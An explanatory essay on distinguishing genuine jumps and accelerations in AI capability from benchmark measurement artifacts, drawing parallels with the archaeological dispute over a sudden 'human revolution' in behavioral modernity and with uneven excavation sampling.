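# Telling real jumps in AI capability from measurement artifacts, with lessons from the behavioral modernity debate

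## Background: sudden changes in ability and the indirect records of them

Archaeologists who study the origins of the modern mind and analysts who track artificial intelligence (AI) both want to know when an ability appeared and how fast it grew, and both have to work from its traces. Archaeologists cannot test a person who lived 80,000 years ago, so they infer what people could do from the surviving stone, bone, shell and pigment they worked.

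AI models are easier to study because anyone can question the public ones. But companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves and fit the rest with safeguards that interfere with testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in 2026 Anthropic did not release its model Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so outsiders could not evaluate it. They could test Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered roughly 8 percent of the tasks in one set of tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis.

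The archaeological record and the record of AI test results both contain long periods of little apparent change followed by short periods of rapid change. Ability may really have jumped at those points, or researchers may have dug in a new place or switched to a new test.

### Capability, proxy and artifact

A capability is what a person or system can do under favorable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it done. A proxy is something researchers can observe, such as a bead, a test score or a bug report, and use as evidence of a capability they cannot observe directly. For AI, the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score models.

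It is tempting to treat a benchmark score as a property of the model, like its size. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that it is an observation, which a model, an instrument and a protocol produce together. In simplified form:

score = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + error

Here *θ* is the capability, *h* the benchmark version, *p* the prompts and tools, *r* the computing budget and *j* the scoring procedure. The score can change even if *θ* stays the same.

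When that happens, the result is a measurement artifact, which is a pattern in the record that comes from how people collected, preserved, scored or combined the evidence. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives a clear example from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark the company runs. The re-released Fable 5 solved 54.8 percent of the tasks, about 10 points fewer than at its June debut. The biggest change in between was a new filter for cybersecurity risks, which also caught harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. Customers who needed code fixed did get a worse service, but the drop was an artifact when taken as evidence of what Fable 5 itself could do.

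### Jumps and accelerations

A jump, or discontinuity, is a change in level far larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. An acceleration is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, with or without a jump.

Suppose a capability score has been rising steadily by 14 points a year. A jump on January 1 would add seven points at once and leave the yearly rate unchanged. An acceleration on that date would double the rate to 28 points a year without immediately changing the score. On July 1, the score would be seven points above the old trend in either case, so it would be impossible to tell which had happened from that day's score alone. By the following January, the score would still be seven points above the old trend after a jump, but 14 points above it after an acceleration. Telling the two apart therefore requires scores from several releases spread over time.

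### Measuring a jump in years

Jumps in different fields come in different units, and "far larger than the previous trend" needs a number. AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI was likely to advance abruptly, looked for precedents in the history of technology and measured all of them in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the rule:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ previous yearly rate − years elapsed

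Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years of progress. If the past trend was exponential, the same calculation works on the logarithm of the metric.

AI Impacts recorded every jump of ten years or more and classed those of at least a hundred years as large. A jump counted as robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. Because of the subtraction at the end of the formula, if a century passes without progress and then a century's worth arrives at once, the size of the jump is zero.

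AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. These trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress. Fourteen of the jumps were both large and robust, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times its power, a jump of some 7,000 years' worth of progress. The researchers chose trends that looked jumpy, so their figures give at best an upper limit on how common such events are. Neither of the AI trends they checked, in chess and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years.

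Several of the cases depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. Warship sizes fit a steeper, hyperbolic curve better, and against that curve the same ship was 11 or 13 years ahead. Two eighteenth-century cotton gins seem to be jumps of over a thousand years each, but AI Impacts suspects that it lacks data on the machines in between. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, multiplied the record crossing speed by about four, although airplanes had been getting faster gradually. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that no airplane could set a crossing record until one had the range to cross, and by then airplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record.

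Grace also noticed that jumps and accelerations tended to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to watch for faster progress afterwards.

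The same arithmetic applies to AI, over much shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research organization, rates models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and since then the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year. A model released seven points above that trend line would be a half-year jump, because the line would take another six months to reach the same score. (AI Impacts would measure from the last record instead of from a fitted line; the answers agree if that record lay on the line.) Epoch AI's line, extended past the data behind it, reaches 168 on November 12, 2026, so a model released that day would be a half-year jump if it scored 175.

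That would be unusual. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models behind the trend scored more than about 1.7 points above it, which is six weeks of progress. Epoch AI's model gives a 90 percent probability that the next record holder will score between roughly 164.5 and 174, so 175 would fall just outside that range. The size of the jump in years depends on the earlier rate of progress. Models without the reasoning step had been gaining six points a year, and at that rate the same seven points would count as fourteen months. AI Impacts' thresholds are too large to be useful here, because ten years of progress at the current rate is 140 points, nearly four times the whole gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 in June 2026.

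### A short archaeological timeline

Archaeologists have dated finds rather than a trend line, and some of the dates could be off by thousands of years. They also use period names that scholars defined separately for different parts of the world. The Middle Stone Age is an African period that ran from roughly 300,000 to 40,000 years ago, while the Upper Paleolithic began roughly 45,000 years ago and covers Europe and west Asia. A reader who follows the story from the first period to the second therefore also moves from Africa to Eurasia.

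| Years ago (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 300,000 | The Middle Stone Age begins in Africa. Toolmakers strike flakes from carefully prepared stone cores. The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, date from about this time. |
| 75,000 | People at Blombos Cave in South Africa engrave pieces of ochre and wear shell beads. |
| 45,000 | The Upper Paleolithic begins. Long stone blades, bone and antler tools and personal ornaments become common in Europe. |
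| 40,000 | The Middle Stone Age ends in Africa. Neanderthals disappear from Europe. Carvers in what is now southern Germany make ivory figurines. |
| 36,000 | Painters cover the walls of Chauvet Cave in France with lions, horses and rhinoceroses. |

Behavioral modernity is the set of behaviors, including ornament, art, complex tools and long-distance exchange, that archaeologists once took to mark fully modern human minds. The human revolution hypothesis, which archaeologists have disputed for decades, holds that these behaviors appeared together and abruptly between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. *‘Behavioral modernity’ as a process, not an event, in the human niche* is at the other end of the range of opinion, tracing complex thought and the use of signs back to 400,000 or 300,000 years ago, in more than one human species. On that view, the separate behaviors are old and only their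 combination is recent. Much of the gap of about 300,000 years between the two positions comes from what each side accepts as a proxy.

### The evidence on AI

The simplest evidence about AI capability is a score on one benchmark. For example, a model solves 60 percent of a set of problems, and its successor solves 75 percent. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Researchers therefore have to combine several benchmarks to measure a longer trend.

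That is the purpose of a composite index. ECI combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI works out their relative difficulty by comparing the results of models that took more than one of them. A model scores higher if it does well on the harder benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a slope of 14 points a year is meaningful only in comparison with other slopes. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly without the model being retested.

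METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, timed skilled people on most of them, ran 13 models on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

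Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but they are not an even scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Revising the test can also change the scale. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its tasks, and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Plotting early models on the old version and later models on the new one would therefore show an acceleration of about 20 percent caused by the change of test.

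By 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR responded in November with an expanded task set, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new set includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

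Deployment traces are records of AI use, such as merged code, reported software flaws, submitted papers and revenue. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, lists several recent ones, including the growing role of AI in mathematics papers and a more than twofold rise in near-daily AI use. These traces show how AI is used outside tests, but they also depend on price, habit and access. Company-internal data come from AI developers and are most relevant to models that outsiders cannot test. Examples include OpenAI's spending on AI coding and a METR study from November 2026 which, according to Newsroom America, found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The public version of that study was heavily redacted.

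The proxies can disagree. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of ECI. Agreement between proxies can also be weaker evidence than it seems. In Costa's sample of the public record, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon program, so errors in its tasks or methods could affect most of them.

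### Why the distinction matters

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will score 42 points higher than the best current model, on a scale where the top score has been rising by 14 points a year. On the old trend, this will take three years. A one-time jump equal to half a year of progress shortens that to two and a half years. If the rate of progress has doubled, it will take a year and a half, and if the apparent change was an artifact, it will still take three years.

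Cotra faced this kind of choice when forecasting time horizons in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Recent progress seemed faster, but the evidence was ambiguous, and Cotra raised the forecast only to 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came out within two months. Cotra did not take that figure literally, but still judged the forecast much too conservative.

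Telling real jumps from artifacts matters for safety because, as Kwa and colleagues note, many leading developers have committed to safeguards that depend on measured capabilities. Some company thresholds also refer to the speed of progress itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind ECI, suggests tracking speed because AI systems that automate AI research might set off a rapid acceleration, which an index like ECI could detect. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, argues that continuous progress leaves developers and regulators more time to prepare than sudden jumps do.

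A rule that responds to faster progress may be triggered by a revised benchmark when models haven't improved, or may fail to trigger because a saturated benchmark hides rapid improvement. The right response also depends on whether progress has jumped or accelerated. After a jump, a company needs to test the new model again before relying on old safeguards. After an acceleration, it needs to test more often, because models that used to gain seven points in the six months between tests now gain 14. An acceleration becomes clear only after several releases, so some of that progress will have happened before anyone can be sure of the new rate.

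## How the human revolution was proposed and disputed

The idea of a human revolution came from European archaeology. By the 1920s, archaeologists had divided Europe's Paleolithic, or Old Stone Age, into Lower, Middle and Upper phases, each with its own stone tools. Shea recounts in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (2011) that the contrast between the Middle and Upper phases was so strong that from the 1970s prehistorians called it the "Upper Paleolithic Revolution". In the late 1980s, a Cambridge conference titled "The Human Revolution" extended the idea from Europe to the whole species. Few archaeologists doubt that the European record changes abruptly, but they disagree about whether human ability changed abruptly too.

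### The case for a revolution

Mellars (2002), in *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, lists twelve changes in Europe between about 43,000 and 35,000 years ago. These dates are in radiocarbon years, which run several thousand short of calendar years in this period, so other sources often give older dates for the same events. Toolmakers began to strike long, regular blades instead of mostly flakes. They made new types of scraper and engraving tool, gave their tools more standardized shapes, and carved bone, antler and ivory. People wore beads and pendants, some made from shells that had traveled several hundred kilometers. They cut rows of notches into bones, carved and painted animals, and played flutes made of bird bone. They organized their supply of stone over larger areas, left many more sites in regions such as western France and, more doubtfully, began to bury their dead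 with grave goods.

Some of these twelve observations depend on each other. Archaeologists infer the long-distance exchange from the same shells they count as ornaments, and Mellars reads some of the new stone tools as signs of the new work in bone and antler. But the list ranges from hunting weapons to music, and a better way of striking stone would not explain all of it. According to Mellars, many researchers thought a major change in language, and perhaps in the brain, would produce this kind of burst of symbolic objects.

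People had looked modern long before 50,000 years ago, which was a problem for the proposal. *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens* (Tattersall, 2008) puts the origin of our species between 200,000 and 150,000 years ago, and the fossils from Jebel Irhoud are older still. About 93,000 years ago, people with modern skeletons at Jebel Qafzeh in Israel were making much the same stone tools as Neanderthals at nearby sites. If modern behavior began only 50,000 years ago, people with modern anatomy had lived without it for at least 100,000 years.

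The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed a biological explanation in a 2000 paper, which is excerpted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006). Klein accepted that earlier populations gradually came closer to modern behavior, but argued that until 50,000 years ago their tools were unstandardized and looked much the same over long periods and great distances. They made no unequivocal art or ornaments, dug simple graves, built nothing that left a lasting trace, and were less capable hunters and gatherers. According to Klein, only sites from after 40,000 years ago "routinely" imply the ingenuity and social life of historic hunter-gatherers. Klein thought that the change began in Africa and that an advantageous genetic mutation caused it.

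A mutation that affected only the brain's organization would explain why behavior changed but skeletons did not. It would also leave no trace in fossils, which makes the idea hard to test. Tattersall points out that people with the mutation would also have had to replace people with identical skeletons across the whole Old World in a very short time. According to Shea, Klein attributed the change to a variant of FOXP2, the so-called language gene, but geneticists later found the same variant in Neanderthals. This rules out that variant, though some other mutation could still have been responsible.

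An argument against Klein's mutation does not count against every version of the revolution, because other defenders of a sudden change did not rely on a mutation at that date. Tattersall thinks that the capacity for symbolic thought arose together with the modern skeleton but went unused until a cultural invention, probably language, brought it into use. Ofer Bar-Yosef, who also wrote of an Upper Paleolithic revolution, focused mainly on where it started, and suggested East Africa or the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean.

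Tattersall also gives an example of an artifact that makes change look smooth. On a graph, the average brain size of the human family rises steadily over the past two million years, as if a single lineage had slowly become cleverer, but the averages mix several species that lived at the same time. Although brains grew within at least three lineages, Tattersall thinks much of the steady rise comes from larger-brained species outlasting smaller-brained ones.

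### McBrearty and Brooks on the African record

In the same year as Klein's paper, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks published *The revolution that wasn't*, a review of African archaeology more than a hundred pages long. In the abstract, they treat the revolution as a testable claim. If it happened, modern behaviors should appear suddenly and together between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago.

McBrearty and Brooks found many of the proposed signs of the human revolution in the African Middle Stone Age, tens of thousands of years before the revolution was supposed to have happened and at sites far apart in space and time. They include blades and very small stone tools, bone tools, a wider geographic range, specialized hunting, the use of fish and shellfish, long-distance trade, the processing of pigment, and art and decoration. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people in Africa developed these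 tools and behaviors gradually, beginning as early as 300,000 to 250,000 years ago, and later took them to other parts of the world.

Excavators have since added to the evidence. Science News' *Going Coastal* describes a cave at Pinnacle Point in South Africa where people ate shellfish and collected red pigment about 164,000 years ago. The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't*, which borrows McBrearty and Brooks's title, reports that toolmakers in East Africa early in the Middle Stone Age used obsidian, a volcanic glass, from 25 to 50 kilometers away. They also ground and cut lumps of ochre. Longa (2009), in *Una nota crítica sobre “La revolución que no fue”*, cites 41 pierced shells from Blombos Cave, 39 about 75,000 years old and two about 78,000. The table lists these with other early finds from Africa and Israel.

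| Years ago (approximate) | Place | Find | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 or more | Africa, several sites | Stone blades | Tattersall |
| 164,000 | Pinnacle Point, South Africa | Shellfish remains, 57 pieces of pigment, small blades | Science News |
| 140,000 | Africa | Materials carried over long distances | Tattersall |
| 110,000–90,000 | Skhul and Qafzeh, Israel | Burials with a deer antler and a boar's jaw; pierced shells at Qafzeh | Mellars |
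| 90,000 (disputed) | Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Barbed bone points | Mellars |
| 82,000 | Grotte des Pigeons, Morocco | Shell beads | Tattersall |
| 78,000–75,000 | Blombos Cave, South Africa | Pierced shells, engraved ochre | Longa |
| 70,000 | Klasies River Mouth, South Africa | Small geometric blades for spears or arrows | Mellars |
| 40,000 | Enkapune ya Muto, Kenya | Ostrich eggshell beads | Mellars |

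More than 120,000 years separate the pigment at Pinnacle Point from the beads at Enkapune ya Muto, so these finds do not cluster around 50,000 years ago. By 2002 Mellars, too, accepted that many technological features of the Upper Paleolithic had appeared in Africa at least 20,000 to 30,000 years before they reached Europe.

A single early bead disproves the claim that nobody wore beads before 50,000 years ago, but Klein's claim is about what people did routinely, which is harder to disprove. Suppose that 1% of sites from 80,000 years ago contained beads, and 50% of sites from 40,000 years ago did. The first bead would be very old, but the share of sites with beads would still have risen fiftyfold. To test for such a change, archaeologists have to compare how common a behavior was in each period, not just list the oldest examples.

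McBrearty and Brooks blamed the idea of a revolution on "a profound Eurocentric bias" and on neglect of the African record. Shea describes how such a bias can keep researchers from recognizing evidence against it. In the 1920s and 1930s, archaeologists such as Dorothy Garrod and Louis Leakey applied the European framework in the Near East and Africa. When excavators there found *Homo sapiens* with Lower or Middle Paleolithic tools, archaeologists assumed that the remains dated from just before the revolution, which kept the fossils from counting as evidence against it. Such fossils from Skhul and Qafzeh turned out to be 120,000 to 80,000 years old.

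Brooks had made a similar assumption. According to Discover, she and John Yellen found a carved, barbed bone point at Katanda in 1988. They believed the site was at least 40,000 to 50,000 years old, which seemed far too old for such an object. "We assumed the place was completely screwed up," Brooks recalled. They later defended an age of about 90,000 years, which other archaeologists dispute. Excavators who trusted their first reaction would have dismissed the find as the result of mixed layers.

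### Population replacement in Europe

McBrearty and Brooks attributed the sharp break in Europe to one population replacing another. Neanderthals lived there until *Homo sapiens* arrived, bringing habits their ancestors had developed elsewhere. In many European caves, the upper and lower layers therefore contain the belongings of different peoples.

Suppose that people in Africa acquired ten new behaviors, one every 10,000 years, and that some of their descendants then moved to Europe. An archaeologist who dug only in Europe would find none of the ten behaviors in one layer and all ten in the next. The break would mark the date of the migration, and the European layers would not show that the behaviors had taken about 100,000 years to accumulate.

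The break in the European archaeological record is real, as was the drop in Fable 5's score after another model took over some of its tasks. The European break becomes a measurement artifact only when someone takes it to show how quickly human abilities developed.

The main evidence for replacement is the timing. Mellars notes that art, ornaments, flutes and long-distance shell transport appear in the different regions of Europe at about the same time as the first modern humans. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if Neanderthals had invented all of these independently just as the newcomers were spreading across the continent.

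Blades and simple bone tools are more contentious, because in some areas they may have appeared shortly before modern humans did. Francesco d'Errico and João Zilhão argue that Neanderthals developed them independently. Mellars also considers whether new techniques spread from group to group ahead of the migrants. Better dates could decide between these explanations, but radiocarbon samples of this age are easily contaminated, and the radiocarbon timescale is irregular in this period. An error of a few thousand years can reverse the apparent order of events.

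The replacement was also incomplete. Tattersall wrote in 2008 that there was little if any credible evidence of interbreeding, but two years later geneticists reported Neanderthal DNA in living people.

Longa accepts that modern behavior emerged gradually in Africa, but thinks McBrearty and Brooks were attacking a position that almost nobody held. Klein and Blake Edgar had called the European Upper Paleolithic "simply an outgrowth of behavioural change that occurred in Africa". Bar-Yosef had denied that the revolution took place in Europe, and Mellars had been pointing to early modern features at Klasies River Mouth since 1989. Yet the European version still appears in summaries of the debate. *Expanding the causal menu*, for example, describes the old orthodoxy as the view that the modern package emerged suddenly in Europe.

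Longa allows for a narrower charge of Eurocentrism, against researchers who assumed that the change must have been abrupt in Africa because it was abrupt in Europe. This seems to me the more damaging charge, and it follows from what the defenders accepted.

If migration explains the break in Europe, the break cannot be evidence that behavior changed suddenly in Africa. Evidence for a sudden change would then have to come from African sites, where the record is much sparser.

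### Arguments over what counts as evidence

In reply to the early African finds, Klein wrote that credible claims of art or other modern behavior before 50,000 years ago must involve fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. This caution is reasonable, because a single bead can slip down an animal burrow into an older layer, and accidental scratches can look like a design.

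But a strict rule applied only to the older period can produce a break by itself. Suppose that ten sites from each period contain ornaments, but only two in each period have them in large numbers and in sealed layers. A researcher who applies the strict rule to sites from before 50,000 years ago and accepts every later site will count two sites in the first period and ten in the second. Applying the strict rule to both periods gives two sites in each. The 41 shells from Blombos come close to meeting even the strict rule, because they are numerous and people pierced them in similar ways.

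Tattersall objects that most of the behavior McBrearty and Brooks documented is technology, and he doubts that any Paleolithic method of working stone requires symbolic thought. Blades from 250,000 years ago show that their makers were skilled, but not that the makers used symbols. Only overtly symbolic objects would show that, and the first convincing ones are less than about 100,000 years old. By this standard, the gap between modern anatomy and modern behavior shrinks but does not disappear.

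Christopher Henshilwood, who excavated Blombos, and Curtis Marean, who led the work at Pinnacle Point, criticized the use of trait lists altogether. In *The Origin of Modern Human Behavior* (2003), they argued that many of the traits came from the European record and suited European conditions. People in warm climates have less need for tailored clothing or solid shelters, so the absence of these things is weak evidence about their minds. Many traits were also ambiguous, since a group might start eating shellfish because it had become more inventive or because it had run out of larger game. Researchers had also seldom explained why a given trait should require a modern mind.

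These objections apply to both sides, since McBrearty and Brooks argued for gradual change using much the same list that their opponents used to argue for a revolution. Henshilwood and Marean preferred to look for behavior organized by symbols. That gives the search a clearer theoretical basis, but archaeologists still have to decide which objects were symbols. Tattersall notes that not everyone accepts even the engraved ochre from Blombos as symbolic.

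Shea would abandon the concept of behavioral modernity. It sorts people into modern and not modern, and can easily put living people in the wrong category. When people today strike a few quick flakes from river pebbles, the results can be indistinguishable from the work of *Homo habilis*, a human relative that lived about two million years ago. Shea proposes that archaeologists instead measure behavioral variability, the range of ways people did things.

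As a first attempt, Shea recorded which modes of stone toolmaking were present at East African sites between 284,000 and 6,000 years old. He used the archaeologist Grahame Clark's five modes, which range from simple pebble tools to tiny geometric pieces set in handles. The modes varied widely throughout the period, with no steady accumulation of new ones and no point at which everything changed.

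Shea acknowledges that five modes make a coarse scale. It leaves out beads, paintings and flutes, as well as some later inventions in stone, such as the ground and polished edges that people in Australia were making more than 30,000 years ago. An assemblage that already contains most of the five modes has little room to score higher, much like a model on a saturated benchmark. Shea's result is good evidence against a revolution in East African stoneworking, but weak evidence about symbolic behavior.

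Shea also argues that natural selection would quickly have eliminated any *Homo sapiens* with a limited capacity for varied behavior. Klein could agree, because if a mutation gave some people a large advantage, their descendants should have replaced the others quickly. Shea's argument leaves open when that would have happened.

### Scerri and Will's review

Scerri and Will (2023) reviewed the African evidence region by region in *The revolution that still isn't*, published twenty-three years after McBrearty and Brooks's paper. They tested and rejected three popular ideas: that modern behavior came as a package, that it emerged gradually across the whole of Africa, and that it followed directly from changes in the brain.

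They found that decades of research had not turned up any threshold at which the complete package appeared, and they call the concept theoretically obsolete. This finding agrees with McBrearty and Brooks, but a second one conflicts with their account. Innovations appeared at different times in different parts of Africa and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods of little change in between. *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene* gives an example of this uneven timing from Mieso in Ethiopia, where people were still using the older handaxe technology some 60,000 years after Middle Stone Age tools had appeared elsewhere in eastern Africa.

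Combining records from different regions can make separate, abrupt changes look like a gradual trend. Suppose that people in one region take up pigment and shellfishing 160,000 years ago, people in a second take up beads and burial with grave goods 100,000 years ago, and people in a third take up engraving and hafted blades 70,000 years ago. A list of first dates for the whole continent would grow from two behaviors to four and then to six. This would look like steady accumulation, even though each region changed only once and none ever had more than two of the six behaviors. Migration can mislead in the opposite direction by producing an apparent sudden break.

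Scerri and Will conclude that people across Africa had similar cognitive capacities but expressed them differently, largely because of population size and contact between groups. The uneven timing is strong evidence against a mutation that changed everyone's behavior at once. It is weaker evidence against a brain change that took effect slowly or only under some conditions, since that could also produce an uneven record.

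### Finds from 2025 and 2026

Several recent discoveries have moved first dates back, though they do not all help the same side.

The oldest known rock art is a hand stencil from Muna, an island off Sulawesi in Indonesia. Oktaviana and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that it is at least 67,800 years old, based on the age of the mineral crust on top of the pigment. The stencil counts against the idea that symbolic behavior began 50,000 years ago, and it is far from Europe. It fits both McBrearty and Brooks's gradual account and Tattersall's view that symbolic behavior began within the last 100,000 years or so, because a single date can't show how fast behavior changed.

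The poisoned arrowheads support McBrearty and Brooks more directly. Isaksson, Högberg and Lombard, also writing in January 2026, described in *Science Advances* traces of plant poison on 60,000-year-old stone arrow tips from Umhlatuzana, a rock shelter in South Africa. A slow-acting poison is useful only to hunters prepared to track a wounded animal, so the find suggests planning as well as technical knowledge. It puts a complex hunting method in the African Middle Stone Age about 10,000 years before Klein's date.

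Bone tools have become a less useful marker of modern behavior. De la Torre and colleagues reported in *Nature* in March 2025 that toolmakers at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania were systematically flaking large animal bones 1.5 million years ago, long before *Homo sapiens* existed. This finding supports Henshilwood and Marean's criticism of trait lists, but it weakens Mellars's case less because his list specifies complex and extensively shaped tools.

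The evidence for fire-making comes from Barnham in England. In *Nature* in December 2025, Davis and colleagues described heated sediment, heat-shattered handaxes and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. The site is about 400,000 years old, and the fire-makers were probably early Neanderthals. Tattersall had cautioned in 2008 that early hearths might prove only that people used natural fire. Barnham is evidence that some early people could make fire. The find supports the view that complex behavior arose in more than one human species, but it has little bearing on when people began to use symbols.

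### What archaeologists agree on and what they dispute

*Theoretical and Methodological Approaches to Ecological Changes, Social Behaviour* notes broad agreement that the range and frequency of "modern" behaviors increased after 300,000 years ago. Most archaeologists also accept that many of these behaviors appeared in Africa earlier than in the European Upper Paleolithic, and that the arrival of new people explains much of the break in Europe's archaeological record.

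*Organization of residential space, site function variability, and seasonality of activities* describes Neanderthals who fished, attached stone tools to handles, buried their dead and wore the talons of large birds of prey, at broadly the same time as similar innovations were appearing in Africa. This makes it harder to tie the whole list of modern behaviors to a mutation in our own species. Nicholas Conard goes further and rejects a single African source. In his model, as summarized in *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort*, cultural innovations had several origins and developed at different speeds.

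Researchers still disagree about whether progress accelerated. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* holds that for most of prehistory each new technology led to a very long period without change, and that innovations began to build on one another only about 100,000 years ago. Scerri and Will see long periods without change and little cumulative development within the Middle Stone Age itself. They think populations took many millennia to grow large enough for innovations to build up reliably.

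Archaeologists also haven't settled whether modern behaviors became much more common around 50,000 years ago, as Klein's word "routinely" implies. Finding earlier first examples of these behaviors cannot answer that question. How common a behavior appears to have been in a given period depends on how many sites of that age archaeologists have excavated and how much of what people made has survived in them.

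## Uneven sampling, lost evidence and late first appearances

### Search effort

Archaeologists can find beads only where they dig, and they have dug far more in some places than in others. A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a fraction *p* of the sites from some period contain beads, the chance that *n* excavations will turn up at least one such site is

chance of a find = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

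If 5 percent of sites contain beads, ten excavations have a 40 percent chance of finding any, and a hundred have a 99 percent chance. Two regions where people wore beads equally often can therefore end up with very different records. The oldest bead found will usually come from the region with more excavations.

The record is thin everywhere for such a long period. Kandel, Sommer and colleagues (2023), in *The ROCEEH Out of Africa Database (ROAD)*, describe data on early sites in Africa and Eurasia that their team gathered from 150 years of publications. The database holds 2,400 sites and 24,000 assemblages, or groups of finds, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service. The project covers three million to 20,000 years ago, so if the sites were spread evenly over time, there would be about one for every 1,200 years across all of Africa and Eurasia.

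The real spread is much patchier. *A late Middle Pleistocene Middle Stone Age sequence identified at Wadi Lazalim* maps the North African sites with dated Middle Stone Age remains from before about 130,000 years ago. Including Wadi Lazalim itself, in Tunisia, there are 14 between the Atlantic and the Red Sea. The region covers roughly ten million square kilometers, so on average there is one dated site for an area larger than France. In Europe, by contrast, Mellars could compare the number of sites from one phase to the next within western France alone.

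The record is even sparser in parts of Africa. The Leakey Foundation's *Archaeology in West Africa gives new insights into human history* explains that researchers have favored regions such as eastern Africa, where they know remains survive well. That is a sensible choice for any one team, but it leaves the record for large areas almost blank. By contrast, *Lithic technology and behavioral variability during the Middle Stone Age* (Will, 2016) attributes southern Africa's central place in the debate to a long history of research and the many sites it produced.

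Even within southern Africa, national borders affect the record. *Evidence for Earlier Stone Age ‘coastal use’* reports that researchers in South Africa's Cape provinces have concentrated on the origins of modern behavior on the coast. In Namibia, geologists and diamond companies did most of the work on the coastal plain and reported many Stone Age sites that nobody has studied. Mozambique has only a few known coastal sites. A map of early coastal behavior based on these data would show a center of innovation in South Africa whether or not one existed.

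Europe's site counts have similar problems. *Large scale and regional demographic responses to climatic changes in Europe* notes that plowing and quarrying expose some sites while other land uses hide them, and that a nearby university with a strong tradition in prehistory can raise the count. Distinctive tools also attract attention. Comparing raw site counts from Europe and Africa would therefore mix differences in past behavior with differences in farming, funding and the location of archaeology departments.

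Comparing the share of sites that contain beads is better than comparing the number. If archaeologists have excavated 20 sites from before some date and 400 from after it, and 5 percent of each group contain beads, they will have one early bead site and 20 later ones, a twentyfold rise with no change in the share. The database that Kandel and colleagues built makes such comparisons easier because researchers can use it to count sites and assemblages in successive periods. It also includes a score from zero to three for how systematically excavators collected each assemblage. Shares can still mislead if archaeologists choose sites because they expect to find beads there.

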